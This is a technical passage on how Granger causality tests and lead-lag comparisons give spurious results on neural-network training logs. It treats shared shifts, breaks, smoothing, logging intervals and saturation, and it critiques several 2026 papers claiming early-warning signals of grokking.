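It is hard to know beforehand whether a given log qualifies. Toda and Phillips (1993), in *Vector Autoregressions and Causality*, extended the theory to VARs of any size and called the results "not encouraging". Without knowing the number of unit roots and certain details of the cointegration, a researcher cannot tell which distribution applies. Their earlier paper, *The Spurious Effect of Unit Roots on Exogeneity Tests in Vector Autoregressions* (1991), has a more useful result for training logs. It considers a VAR that includes an irrelevant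 random walk. The Wald statistic keeps its chi-squared distribution if the other series are stationary, but not if they are nonstationary. A wandering weight norm is therefore less likely to distort a test against a stationary gradient norm than a test against another wandering metric.

The rate of false results varies a lot between simulations. Ohanian (1991), in *A Note on Spurious Inference in a Linearly Detrended Vector Autoregression*, added an artificial random walk to a VAR of four economic series. In tests at the 5 percent level, the walk appeared to Granger-cause the economic series up to 60 percent of the time. Maekawa and He (2001), in *On spurious Granger causality*, also reported frequent false results for independent series when one or both were nonstationary. But Cook (2008), in *Further analysis of spurious causality*, found that such results for series with unit roots depended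 heavily on leaving deterministic terms, such as an intercept or a time trend, out of the test regressions.

### A shift that two metrics share

A learning-rate cut can move the averages of two metrics at the same row. Suppose the metrics have no influence on each other:

$$X_t = \mu_t + v_t, \qquad Y_t = \mu_t + w_t.$$

Here $\mu_t$ is −1 in the first half of the log and +1 in the second, and $v_t$ and $w_t$ are independent noise with variance 1. The log has 200 usable points. Over the whole log, each series has mean 0 and variance 2, half from the shift and half from the noise. Any two different readings have a covariance of about 1, whether they come from the same series or not, because they share only the level. (This ignores the few pairs of readings on opposite sides of the shift.)

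With one lag, the restricted regression puts a coefficient of 1/2 on $Y_{t-1}$. Its $R^2$, the share of the variance that it explains, is 1/4, and the residual variance is 3/2. The full regression puts 1/3 on each of $Y_{t-1}$ and $X_{t-1}$, which raises $R^2$ to 1/3 and lowers the residual variance to 4/3. So

$$F = \frac{3/2 - 4/3}{4/3}\times 197 \approx 24.6.$$

The 5 percent cutoff for F is 3.89. The two series are interchangeable, so the test in the other direction gives the same F. A researcher would therefore report feedback between two metrics that never interact.

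This happens because each series helps to estimate the common level. The best forecast of $Y_t$ is the current level $\mu_t$, which the regression doesn't contain. $Y_{t-1}$ and $X_{t-1}$ are both noisy measurements of that level, and together they estimate it better than $Y_{t-1}$ alone. Adding $X_{t-1}$ therefore improves the forecast even though X has no influence on Y. The effect depends on noise in Y, because a noiseless $Y_{t-1}$ would give the level exactly, except in the row where the shift occurs. Anderson, Deistler and Dufour (2016) derived general conditions under which added noise creates spurious Granger causality in stationary series. The two metrics also needn't move in the same direction. If X falls when Y rises, the coefficient on $X_{t-1}$ becomes −1/3 and F stays the same.

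More lags weaken the effect, because several past values of Y already give a good estimate of the level. With $m$ lags, the same calculation gives

$$F \approx \frac{T-2m-1}{2(m+1)^2}.$$

| Lags | F with 200 usable points | 5 percent cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.6 | 3.89 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 3.04 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 2.42 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 1.99 |

These values come from theoretical variances, and in a real sample chance adds about 1 to F on average. With eight lags, F therefore averages about 2, and the test still rejects in roughly half of such logs. A longer log makes the problem worse. With 2,000 usable points and four lags, F is about 40. Even a small shift can cause a false rejection. If the level moves from −0.5 to +0.5, which is one standard deviation of the noise, F is 5.6 with one lag and 200 points.

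Unequal noise can make the false result look one-sided. Suppose X has a noise variance of 0.25 and everything else stays the same. With one lag, the test from X to Y gives an F of about 56, and the test from Y to X gives about 16. X measures the level more accurately than Y does, so it adds more to the prediction of Y than Y adds to the prediction of X. Someone comparing the two F values would conclude that X mainly drives Y, even though the two series differ only in how noisy they are.

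Adding a dummy variable $D_t$, which is 0 before the shift and 1 after it, to both regressions removes the effect. Then $Y_t = -1 + 2D_t + w_t$ describes Y completely, so the lagged values add no predictive power and F follows its usual distribution. If Y also depends on its own past, the regressions need lagged values of $D_t$ as well, because the rows just after the shift have lags from before it. The dummy must also switch at the right date. If it switches ten rows late, ten rows are left at the wrong level and F is still about 2.9 before chance variation, which will often push it above the cutoff.

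A linear trend acts like a shift spread over the whole log. For two independent series with unit noise around trends that rise by 0.035 per row, or 7 over 200 rows, the same reasoning gives an F of about 49 with one lag. Zapata, Hudson and Garcia, in *Identifying Causal Relationships Between Nonstationary Stochastic Processes*, simulated Granger tests on independent series with trends of this slope and steeper. The trends had little effect with 75 observations but distorted the test on the raw data with 200. Either differencing or subtracting a linear trend corrected the distortion.

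Wu and colleagues provide evidence for using dummies and trend terms, though their regressions had no lagged predictors. Plain regression found a false relationship in 99 to 100 percent of samples when two independent series had trends and at least one changed slope. The rate fell to between 4 and 8 percent after they added a time trend, a term for any break in the predicted series, and a correction for autocorrelated errors where necessary. They assumed the break dates were known, which is reasonable for a scheduled learning-rate cut but not for grokking.

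Their simulations also show that changing the standard errors alone may not be enough. With 100 values, no break and a carry-over of 0.9 in both series, a regression with a trend term still gave false results more than 30 percent of the time when they used Newey-West standard errors, which are commonly used to allow for autocorrelation. Estimating the autocorrelation and removing it from the data reduced the rate to below 7 percent. A Granger test already does something similar by including lagged values of Y, but these compensate poorly when the regression omits a change in the level of the series.

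### Breaks at different times

Ventosa-Santaulària and Vera-Valdés (2008), in *Granger-Causality in the presence of structural breaks*, studied independent series whose breaks need not coincide. Each series follows one of two processes:

$$w_t = \mu + \beta t + \gamma\,DT_t + u_t \qquad\text{or}\qquad w_t = \mu + \theta\,DU_t + u_t.$$

The noise $u_t$ is independent from row to row. $DU_t$ switches from 0 to 1 after the break, and $DT_t$ is 0 until the break and then counts the rows since. The first process is a trend that changes slope, and the second is a level that shifts. The test uses one lag of each series. Ventosa-Santaulària and Vera-Valdés show that F is of order $T$ for every combination of these processes, including broken trends after differencing. They conclude that a long enough sample will always produce a false result.

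Their simulations used broken trends, with one break 30 percent of the way through the sample and the other at 70 percent. With 50 observations, the test rejected the null hypothesis of no causality in 99 percent of samples on the raw series and in 93 percent when they differenced both. The lowest rate was 37 percent, when they differenced only one series. With 100 observations, every combination gave a rate of at least 98 percent. They also tested whether simulated broken trends "caused" the real US gross national product or money supply. The rejection rate rounded to 100 percent, whether or not they differenced the data.

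These results overstate the danger for a standard test because the regressions contain no intercept, and that omission can cause false results even without a break. For example, if two independent series have a constant mean of 1 and unit noise, $X_{t-1}$ partly substitutes for the missing constant, as it did for the missing level above, and 200 points again give an F of about 25. This agrees with Cook's finding about deterministic terms.

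Even with an intercept, breaks at different times still inflate F, though much less than breaks that coincide. Suppose X shifts from −1 to +1 after 30 percent of the log and Y makes the same shift after 70 percent. With one lag, an intercept and 200 points, F is about 3.0 before the contribution of chance, compared with 24.6 when the shifts coincide. With 2,000 points it is about 30, so F does grow with $T$. *Spurious regression under broken trend stationarity* reports a similar pattern in regressions without lags, where breaks make the spurious relationship less severe and its strength depends on where the breaks fall relative to each other.

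Ventosa-Santaulària and Vera-Valdés report a false rejection rate of 93 percent for differenced series with 50 observations, which is also hard to reconcile with their published settings. With the slopes they list, the means of the differenced series shift by only 0.01 and 0.02, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Shifts that small should barely affect the test, which suggests a mistake in either the listed slopes or the table of results.

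Their main point about differencing does not depend on those numbers. Differencing turns a change of slope into a shift in the mean. If the final decay of a warmup-stable-decay schedule steepens the trends of two metrics at the same row, differencing both metrics reproduces the shared-shift example. The harm depends on how large the slope change is relative to the noise in the differences. Differencing turns a shared jump in level into a single outlying row, which can also mislead the test.

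The Dickey-Fuller test, a routine check, may not catch this. Its null hypothesis is a unit root, and researchers often apply it and difference any series for which it does not reject. Ventosa-Santaulària and Vera-Valdés show that when a trend has a break, the result can depend on where the break falls, so the test may indicate a unit root that isn't there. After differencing, the test rejects a unit root in large samples, and the series appears safe to use even though its mean still shifts.

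A log can also contain a series with a broken trend and another that follows a random walk, such as a loss whose slope changes and a weight norm that wanders. Zhang and Zhang (2011), in *Spurious Granger causality between a broken-trend stationary process and a stochastic trend*, simulated independent pairs of this kind. The rate of false results varied with the sample length and the parameters, whether or not the test regressions included deterministic terms. A test based on ranks partly avoided the problem if its regressions included an intercept and a trend. Mixed pairs may be more prone to false results than two random walks. According to *Spurious Granger Causalities in Integrated Autoregressive Moving Average Processes*, the F statistic converges to a nonstandard distribution when both series have unit roots, but grows in proportion to the sample length $T$ when one has a unit root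 and the other is stationary around a trend.

### Noise that changes size

A series can have a constant mean and still violate the test's assumptions if the variance of its noise changes. Changing variance distorts the test most when both metrics are noisy at the same time, as they may be early in a run or at a high learning rate.

Two independent series, X and Y, might have mean zero, no memory, and a variance that drops from 1 to 0.01 after the first tenth of the log. The noisy early rows then supply nearly all of the information about whether X predicts Y, but the test counts every row equally. It therefore underestimates the uncertainty in $b_1$, and F with one lag averages about 8.4 instead of 1. With 200 usable points, the test gives a false result about half the time at the 5 percent level. If the noisy stretch fills half of the log, that rate is about 16 percent.

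If only Y's noise changes and X keeps a constant variance, the false positive rate stays close to 5 percent. If X is noisy when Y is quiet and quiet when Y is noisy, the rate falls well below 5 percent, and the test also becomes less likely to detect a weak real link. Standard errors that allow for unequal variances correct the false positive rate in large samples, but 20 noisy rows are too few for that correction to be reliable. The estimated coefficient would also mostly reflect those 20 rows.

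### Links that the test misses

A Granger test can miss a real influence if its sign changes between phases of training, as the short-window correlations in Xu's GPT-2 log did. Suppose $Y_t = b\,X_{t-1} + \text{noise}$, where X and the noise both have variance 1, and $b$ is 0.5 for the first 100 rows and −0.5 for the next 100. A test on either half gives an F of about 24. Over all 200 rows, the opposite effects cancel, so the pooled coefficient is close to zero and the test rejects the null hypothesis only about 7 percent of the time.

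The effects in the two halves cancel completely only if the halves carry equal weight. If X has ten times as much variance in the first half as in the second, the pooled coefficient is about 0.41 and the test readily finds a link, but the positive sign is correct only for the first half. *Granger Causality in the Presence of Structural Changes* points out more generally that Granger tests can mislead when coefficients are not constant, and proposes a Bayesian model to detect the breaks first. Other tests allow for unstable coefficients directly.

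A single loss spike can also hide a link. If $b$ is 0.5 throughout the log of 200 points, F is about 49. Now suppose a spike raises one value of Y by 50 standard deviations of the noise. That row increases the residual sums of squares of the two regressions from about 250 and 200 to about 2,750 and 2,700. The difference is still around 50, but F falls to about 3.6, just below the cutoff.

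## Why a smooth metric seems to lead an abrupt one

Two metrics in a training log can depend on the same underlying change in the network but respond to it differently. One rises gradually over thousands of steps, while the other jumps, as test accuracy does in grokking. On a plot, the gradual metric appears to move first. A Granger test may also indicate that it leads, even if neither metric influences the other and neither is ahead in time.

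### Two readings of one quantity

Suppose that a network's progress on a task is a hidden quantity $z = t/10{,}000$, where $t$ is the optimizer step. The log contains a smooth metric $s$ and the test accuracy $a$, and both are logistic curves in $z$ with the same centre:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z-0.8)/0.05}}, \qquad a = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z-0.8)/0.01}}.$$

The curves differ only in width, which is 0.05 for the smooth metric and 0.01 for accuracy. Which curve comes first depends on the level at which a researcher compares them.

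| Level | Smooth metric | Accuracy | Smooth metric is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | step 6,528 | step 7,706 | 1,178 steps earlier |
| 50 percent | step 8,000 | step 8,000 | level with accuracy |
| 95 percent | step 9,472 | step 8,294 | 1,178 steps later |

The smooth metric leads accuracy by $400\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$ steps at level $p$, so it is ahead below 50 percent and behind above it. Yet either metric can be calculated exactly from the other at the same step, since $a/(1-a) = \left(s/(1-s)\right)^5$.

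Researchers often use a different threshold for each metric, which can lengthen the lead. If they date the smooth metric from when it has made 5 percent of its movement, and accuracy from when it reaches 95 percent, the usual grokking onset, the lead is 1,766 steps. A more precise measurement lengthens the lead further. If the smooth metric has noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, an alarm set at three standard deviations goes off at step 5,097, which is 3,197 steps before the onset.

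The same thing happens with real metrics. In the transformers Mehendale and Chopra studied, the effective rank of one weight matrix drops sharply around grokking. They counted the drop as starting when its rate first reached 20 percent of its peak. On average, the drop started 1,888 steps before the grokking onset, so the rank seems to lead. But in 28 of 29 networks the drop started only after test accuracy had reached 10 percent, and on average it was steepest 905 steps after the onset. The rank can therefore be described as leading or lagging accuracy, depending on which points are compared.

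The size of a lag can depend on a threshold even when its sign doesn't. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, measured the lag between test accuracy passing 90 percent and the effective rank of a network's embedding settling to within a chosen tolerance of its final value. With a tolerance of 20 percent of the total drop in rank, the lag was 0.65 times the number of steps before grokking, and with 5 percent it was 1.46 times. The sign could not have changed, because the search for the settling point began only after the network had grokked. Truong's firmer claim is that the lag was at least 10,000 steps whatever the tolerance.

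Comparing the steepest points of two curves avoids having to choose a level. In the logistic example, both curves are steepest at step 8,000, so the lead disappears. This works because each curve is symmetric about its centre. A metric that rises quickly and levels off slowly is steepest early in its rise, so it could still seem to lead.

### Saturation in a Granger test

Accuracy is close to 0 percent for most of the time before the jump and close to 100 percent afterwards, so its value during these flat stretches contains almost no information about $z$. At step 7,000, accuracy is 0.005 percent and the smooth metric is 11.9 percent. If both readings have noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the smooth metric locates the network's progress to within about 48 steps, while accuracy locates it only to within about 22,000 steps, which is longer than the run. Accuracy is more precise only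 within about 300 steps of the centre, where its curve is much steeper.

This makes the smooth metric's past useful for predicting accuracy in a Granger test. Just before the jump, accuracy's own past looks the same as it did thousands of steps earlier, so the restricted regression cannot predict the jump. The smooth metric has already risen part of the way by then. The smooth metric minus accuracy is positive before step 8,000 and negative after it, so a regression that includes both can use the difference as a rough sign that accuracy is about to rise.

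The table shows the effect calculated for a log of 16,000 steps with a row every 200 steps. The values are F statistics with one lag, leaving out the contribution of chance. The 5 percent cutoff is about 3.97.

| Series tested | Noise in each metric | F, smooth to accuracy | F, accuracy to smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw values | none | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Raw values | 0.01 | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| Differences | none | 8.1 | 0.7 |
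| Differences | 0.01 | 6.4 | 6.6 |

In the first three rows, the test finds a one-way link from the smooth metric to accuracy. Nothing is random in the noiseless cases, so a p-value is meaningless there, though software would still print one (about 0.02 for the first row). Differencing does not help, because the smooth metric starts to change several rows before accuracy does.

The last row of the table shows feedback instead. Noise in the smooth metric makes it harder to estimate how fast the metric is rising from its own past, and the jump in accuracy supplies some of the missing information. If only accuracy is noisy, the F from accuracy to the smooth metric falls back to 0.6. The theory for stationary series has a similar asymmetry. Anderson, Deistler and Dufour (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Granger Causality to Errors-in-Variables, Linear Transformations, and Subsampling*, prove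 that independent noise in the predictor cannot create a link where there was none, but noise in the predicted series generally can, unless the two series are completely independent. They also show that the false link is small when the noise is small. For weak noise, the spurious improvement in prediction is roughly proportional to the square of the noise variance.

Saturation can also favour the abrupt metric. In the simpler networks that Mehendale and Chopra trained, effective rank fell mostly after test accuracy had reached 100 percent, and changes in accuracy predicted later changes in rank more reliably than the reverse. Because accuracy was flat for most of training, they concluded that their Granger tests "largely restate the order of the two pulses". Each run has only one pulse of change in each metric, so thousands of flat measurements add little evidence about which metric drives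 the other.

Two sensors that pick up the same brain signal with separate noise can seem to influence each other, much as two metrics with a shared shift can. In *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality*, Winkler, Panknin and colleagues (2015) study a check that repeats the test with the rows in reverse order. The check uses a net score, the strength of the link from X to Y minus that of the link from Y to X. A real one-way influence should give a smaller net score on the reversed data, and the strictest version of the check requires the sign to flip. Mixtures of independent sources give the same score in both directions of time, so the check correctly rejects them.

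The noiseless logistic example also fails the time-reversal check, because reversing the log turns each rising curve into its mirror image and leaves every F statistic unchanged. This again depends on the curves being symmetric. Winkler and colleagues prove their guarantees for stationary linear series, so a real training log with a fast rise and a slow levelling-off could still pass the check without any influence between the metrics.

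### Averaging windows

Researchers often smooth noisy metrics before plotting or testing them. A trailing average, which replaces each value with the mean of that value and the ones just before it, delays the series by about half the window's length. With a row logged every 200 steps, an 11-row trailing average moves the point where accuracy crosses 50 percent from step 8,000 to step 9,000. The delay is longer for higher thresholds, because the average reaches them only when nearly the whole window lies after the jump. The first logged row above 95 percent moves from step 8,400 to step 10,200, so an unsmoothed metric gains 1,800 steps of lead over accuracy.

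A centred average uses rows on both sides of the one it replaces, so later values affect earlier rows. Averaging over 11 rows leaves the 50 percent crossing in place but moves the first row above 5 percent from step 7,800 to step 7,000, so the smoothed accuracy starts to rise before the original does. Mehendale and Chopra tested their own five-row centred average on artificial data, together with their rule for choosing the steepest point. The method located a 1,000-step ramp correctly but placed a sudden change two rows, or 500 steps, too early. They point out that this error would make the lag they reported between grokking and compression too short.

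A centred average is worse in a Granger test, because the supposed past of X then contains the future. Let Y be pure noise with no memory, and let X be an exact copy of Y. Replace X by its three-row centred average:

$$\bar X_{t-1} = \frac{Y_{t-2} + Y_{t-1} + Y_t}{3}.$$

The predictor now includes $Y_t$, the value the test is meant to predict. With one lag and 200 usable rows, F is about 197. With two lags, the regression can recover $Y_t$ exactly by subtracting $Y_{t-1}$ and $Y_{t-2}$.

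A trailing average uses only past and current values, but it delays the series, and a delay can also reverse the apparent direction of an influence. In an example from Anderson and colleagues, a series B drives another series A two rows later. If B is delayed by three rows and A is left unchanged, the effect appears in the log one row before its cause, so A Granger-causes the delayed B.

Not every kind of smoothing has this effect on the test, even if it delays the curve on a plot. An exponential moving average is the common choice for training plots. It keeps a fraction $\beta$ of its previous value at each row:

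$$\bar Y_t = \beta \bar Y_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,Y_t.$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, the average lags a steady trend by nine rows. But the smoothed series contains the same information as the original, since $Y_t = (\bar Y_t - \beta\bar Y_{t-1})/(1-\beta)$, and a regression that includes enough past values can undo the smoothing. Anderson and colleagues prove more generally that, for stationary series, if X does not Granger-cause Y, smoothing either series separately will not create a link, provided the smoothing uses only present and past values and can be stably undone from present and past values. A pure delay fails this condition because undoing it requires future values. A trailing average with equal weights narrowly fails it because it removes some regular oscillations completely.

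Smoothing can still change the result of a test with a limited number of lags. Barnett and Seth (2011), in *Behaviour of Granger causality under filtering*, found that inferences often changed after they filtered the data, because filtering greatly increased the number of lags required in the model. Anderson and colleagues show that an invertible filter can change Granger causality itself if the filter mixes the series, which contradicts Barnett and Seth's claim that no invertible filter affects it. The counterexample starts with two unrelated noise series, A and B, and adds half of A's previous value to B. This can be undone, but A now helps to predict the new B. A training log could contain such a link if the program computes one metric partly from the previous value of another.

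Invariance also fails for predictions more than one row ahead, as *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* (Barnett and Seth, 2016) shows. A researcher therefore cannot rely on it when testing whether a smoothed metric predicts accuracy ten rows later, perhaps to find an early warning.

Some metrics have a built-in averaging window because they are calculated from several recent updates or checkpoints. Changing the window's length changes the metric itself as well as its delay. In Xu's work on GPT-2, whether the update ratio appears to lead or follow the validation loss depends on the window length.

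### Logging intervals

A threshold crossing appears in a log at the first row after it happens. In the logistic example, logging a row every 1,000 steps would put the two 5 percent crossings at steps 7,000 and 8,000, giving a lead of 1,000 steps instead of 1,178. With a row every 2,000 steps, both crossings would appear at step 8,000. When both metrics are logged at the same steps, the measured lead can be too long or too short by almost one logging interval.

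Logging two metrics at different intervals makes the more frequently logged one appear to change earlier than it should relative to the other. Test accuracy may be logged less often than a weight statistic because it requires running the network on held-out data. If accuracy is logged every 1,000 steps and the weight statistic every 100, the recorded threshold crossing is late by an average of 500 steps for accuracy and 50 for the weight statistic. This adds about 450 steps to the weight statistic's apparent lead.

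Sparse logging can also create a link in a Granger test. Suppose that shocks $\varepsilon_t$ with variance 1 affect a metric Y immediately and again, at half strength, three rows later. Another metric, X, only repeats Y's latest shock one row late:

$$Y_t = \varepsilon_t + \tfrac12\varepsilon_{t-3}, \qquad X_t = \varepsilon_{t-1}.$$

In the full log, Y's past determines all the earlier shocks, so X adds nothing. If the log keeps only every second row, the shock $\varepsilon_{t-3}$ first affects Y in a dropped row, but it is still present in $X_{t-2}$, the previous remaining value of X. Adding X then reduces the error variance from 1.25 to 1, and with one lag and 200 usable rows, F is about 49. The test therefore indicates that X influences Y, although X only echoes Y.

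Theorists have disagreed about when this can happen. Solo (2015), in *State Space Methods for Granger-Geweke Causality Measures*, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of Granger causality, and argues that if the strong form is absent from the full log, it is also absent when the log keeps fewer rows. Anderson and colleagues give a counterexample to an earlier version of this claim, in which X influences Y neither with a delay nor within the same row, but a link appears after every second row is removed. The echo example supports them. Solo also points out that the reverse question is more important, because a researcher sees only the sparse log and wants to know whether a one-way link there implies a one-way link in the full process.

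Real influences look weaker as the rows get further apart. In the continuous-time model that Barnett and Seth analysed in 2016, the strength of a real link fell exponentially once the interval between readings was longer than the influence's delay. The decline was not always smooth, since the link almost vanished at some intervals, and using fewer readings sometimes made it easier to detect. It is therefore worth retesting a training log with every second or third row removed, but a link that disappears may still be real.

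### A detector that followed its window

Mehendale and Chopra give a clear example of a lead that came from the method of measurement. They tested whether the Fourier inverse participation ratio could predict grokking without using test labels. This metric measures how closely each hidden unit's weights follow a single wave over the numbers that the network adds. The program takes the Fourier transform of each unit's weights, scales it to length 1, sums the fourth powers of the magnitudes, and averages these sums over all units. A unit tuned to one frequency scores 0.5, while one with unstructured weights scores about 0.02 to 0.03.

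The detector calculated the metric's mean and standard deviation over a baseline window at the start of training. It then gave a warning at the first row after the window where the metric was more than three standard deviations above that mean. In the simpler network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the warning came before the grokking onset in all 15 runs. The median lead was 10,000 steps with a 2,500-step baseline window, 7,500 steps with a 5,000-step window, and 2,500 steps with a 10,000-step window.

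In each case, the window and the lead add up to 12,500 steps, which is about when these networks grokked. The detector went off in the first row after the window in 14 or 15 of the 15 runs, so choosing the window in effect set the lead. It also went off in all five networks trained on random labels, which could never grok because they had no rule to learn.

A steady trend is enough to cause this kind of warning, at a time that doesn't depend on when the network groks. If a metric rises in a straight line without noise, its standard deviation over a window of length $W$ is $W/\sqrt{12}$ times its slope, so it passes the three-standard-deviation threshold at $W/2 + 3W/\sqrt{12}$, or about $1.37W$, whatever the slope. A metric that rises with the square of time passes it at about $1.11W$. The Fourier metric passed it sooner than that, which suggests that its rise was accelerating faster.

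The transformers gave a less extreme result. The median lead was 7,625 steps with a 2,500-step window and 5,250 steps with a 5,000-step window, and the detector never went off in the first row after either window. But it also went off in all seven transformers that never grokked, so the metric seems to rise during training whether or not the network is about to generalize.

It would be useful to test other proposed early signals of grokking in the same way, by changing the baseline window and including runs that never grok. Mehendale and Chopra tried 63 combinations of metric, window and threshold on the MLP, and only one gave an early warning in every run without a false alarm. This was the gradient norm with a 5,000-step window and a threshold of three standard deviations. With a 2,500-step window, it gave false alarms in all five random-label networks, and with a 10,000-step window, it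 was early in only three of the 15 runs. They regard the successful combination as exploratory because they had tried so many.

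## Metrics said to rise or fall before grokking

Several papers from 2026 report when metrics change relative to grokking. A measure of curvature rises beforehand, and so does the error of a linear model fitted to the network's predictions, at least in some runs. Effective rank keeps falling long after test accuracy has jumped. These claims are hard to compare because the papers date grokking differently and only one gives a false-alarm rate.

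### The commutator defect

One gradient step on a batch A followed by one on a batch B usually ends at slightly different weights from the same two steps in reverse order. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, measures this difference with the commutator defect:

$$D = \frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\delta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\delta g_B\rVert}.$$

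Here $\theta_{AB}$ is the parameters after a step on batch A and then one on batch B, $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the two batches' gradients at the starting point, and $\delta$ is a trial step size of 0.001. If each batch's gradient is the same everywhere, the order of the steps makes no difference, so a nonzero defect requires curvature.

The defect also depends on the size of the gradients. In the one-parameter model, with the same curvature $h$ on both batches, the two end points differ by $\delta^2h(g_A-g_B)$, which gives

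$$D = h\left|\frac{1}{g_A}-\frac{1}{g_B}\right|.$$

If both gradients shrink to a tenth of their size, the defect rises tenfold even if the curvature stays the same. Gradients tend to shrink as a network fits its training data, whether or not it later groks. In a real network the curvature changes too, so it would help to log the gradient norm along with the defect.

Xu trained transformers with about 290,000 parameters on arithmetic modulo 97. Four operations grokked, including addition and subtraction, with three seeds each. The defect's onset is the first step where it is above 20 and also above ten times its baseline, the median of the first three measurements. Grokking is defined as 90 percent test accuracy. The onset came before grokking in all 12 runs, by 600 to 1,600 steps and an average of 1,117. In one subtraction run, the onset came at step 2,000 and grokking at step 3,600.

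If the metric's onset were equally likely to fall before or after grokking, the chance of it coming first in all 12 runs would be 1 in 4,096. Xu reports this as a significant result, but it's the wrong comparison for a metric that starts to grow early in every run. The average grokking step ranged from about 1,900 to 3,400 across the four operations, so any metric that reliably passed its threshold in the first thousand steps would probably get the same p-value.

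The defect also grew in runs that never grokked. For two further operations, $a^2+ab+b^2$ and $a^3+ab$, test accuracy never exceeded 78 percent, but the defect grew to 30 to 50 times the baseline. In the grokking runs it grew to 500 to 2,000 times the baseline, so the final sizes do not overlap. The curves overlap early in training, though, and Xu concedes that the defect separates the two groups only in retrospect. A threshold of 100 times the baseline would separate them, but the defect would cross it later, perhaps too late to serve as a warning. When trained without weight decay, the four grokking operations showed comparable defect growth but did not generalize.

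### A power law that a fixed alarm reproduces

Xu then varied the learning rate from 0.00003 to 0.01 and found that the lead grew faster than the time to grokking:

$$t_{\text{grok}} - t_{\text{onset}} \propto t_{\text{grok}}^{1.27}.$$

The defect's lead was 95 percent of the time to grokking at the lowest learning rate, but only 24 percent at 0.003. The fit uses 43 runs with a detectable onset. Four operations grokked at all six rates, which would make 72 grokking runs with three seeds each, so it probably includes no lead from many of those runs. At the highest rate, networks grokked after about 200 steps and the defect peaked at only 20 to 60, so it could give little warning.

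Xu (2026) repeated the measurements on two other tasks in a second paper, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*. In SCAN, the network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it tracks how deeply the brackets in a string are nested. The fitted exponents were 1.18 for 11 SCAN runs and 1.13 for 14 Dyck runs. Xu takes exponents above 1 as evidence of a universal property of grokking that makes the warning most useful in slow runs.

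An exponent above 1 doesn't require the defect to carry any information. If an alarm always goes off at step $c$, whatever the network is doing, the lead is $t_{\text{grok}} - c$, and its slope on a log-log plot is $t_{\text{grok}}/(t_{\text{grok}} - c)$, which is always above 1. With the SCAN paper's grokking steps and an alarm at step 1,000 in all 11 runs, the fitted exponent is 1.21 and $R^2$ is 0.985. Xu's fit to the real defect onsets has an $R^2$ of 0.990, barely better than the fixed alarm's.

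Some Dyck onsets come close to being a fixed alarm. At a learning rate of 0.001, the onset was at step 200 for every seed. Xu measured the defect every 100 steps in these runs, so step 200 is at most the third measurement and falls inside the baseline period. The lead then depends almost entirely on how one dates grokking, and the paper does this in two ways:

| Seed | Defect onset | First 95 percent accuracy | Sustained 98 percent accuracy | Lead, first date | Lead, second date |
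|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 200 | 600 | 2,900 | 400 | 2,700 |
| 137 | 200 | 1,400 | 4,400 | 1,200 | 4,200 |
| 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | 7,500 | 800 | 7,300 |

"Sustained" means three evaluations in a row. This requirement is reasonable because accuracy can swing back and forth at high learning rates. In one Dyck run at a learning rate of 0.01, accuracy first passed 98 percent at step 900 but did not stay above it for three evaluations until step 11,900. The defect onset was also at step 900, so the lead is zero steps if measured to the first crossing and 11,000 if measured to the sustained one.

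The second paper also reports no false positives on SCAN and Dyck, on the grounds that none of the six control runs, which Xu trained without weight decay, grokked. But a false positive is a defect onset in a run that doesn't grok, so the number of false positives is the number of those six runs that had a defect onset.

### A detector with a false-alarm rate

In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) tested their signal both on runs that grokked and on runs that did not. Every two steps, they recorded the log-probability that a small transformer gave to the correct answer on each of 100 training examples. They summarized each set of 100 numbers by 19 quantiles, so the training log became a time series with 19 values per row.

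Wang and colleagues then cut the log into windows of 500 steps. In each window, Hankel dynamic mode decomposition stacks several successive rows into one vector and uses least squares to find the matrix that best maps each vector to the next. This is essentially a VAR with several lags. The method keeps only the main patterns in the matrix, runs them forward from the start of the window, and compares the result with the real series. The residual is the size of the error relative to the size of the series. A high residual means that one set of linear coefficients fits the window badly, as one would expect if the coefficients were changing. Wang and colleagues propose using the residual to find the part of training where grokking takes place.

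Wang and colleagues trained the network on addition modulo 97 for at most 6,000 steps and counted a run as grokking if it reached 99 percent test accuracy. They left out runs with a weight decay of 2, which generalized early. The test set had 17 runs with new seeds, of which five grokked and 12 did not. The AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen grokking run scores higher than a randomly chosen other run, was about 0.93, which corresponds to 56 of the 60 possible pairs. Because there were so few runs, the 95 percent interval is wide, from 0.75 to 1.

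An AUROC does not say when the alarm goes off or how often it is wrong. For that, Wang and colleagues compare the residual with a baseline from the same run:

| Alarm rule | Alarms before grokking, out of 5 runs | Alarms in other runs, out of 12 | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 times the baseline | 5 | 11 | 1,774 steps |
| Above 10 times the baseline in two successive windows | 4 | 6 | 1,068 steps |
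| Above 20 times the baseline | 2 | 3 | not given |

They chose the middle rule, which has a true-positive rate of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.50. The four alarms that came before grokking had a median lead of 1,068 steps, with an interval of 142 to 2,426, and the lower end is shorter than one window. In the fifth grokking run, the alarm came after grokking. Including it lowers the median to 574 steps, with an interval that starts at −226.

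An alarm unrelated to grokking could produce these counts. Ten alarms assigned at random among the 17 runs would cover at least four of the five grokking runs 28 percent of the time. This comparison somewhat understates the detector's performance, because a run that never groks has all 6,000 steps in which to raise a false alarm, while a true alarm must come before the jump. But in a second set of runs, with seeds 42 to 45, the rule gave no alarms in either the five grokking runs or the 11 others. Wang and colleagues report this result and do not claim to have calibrated the threshold.

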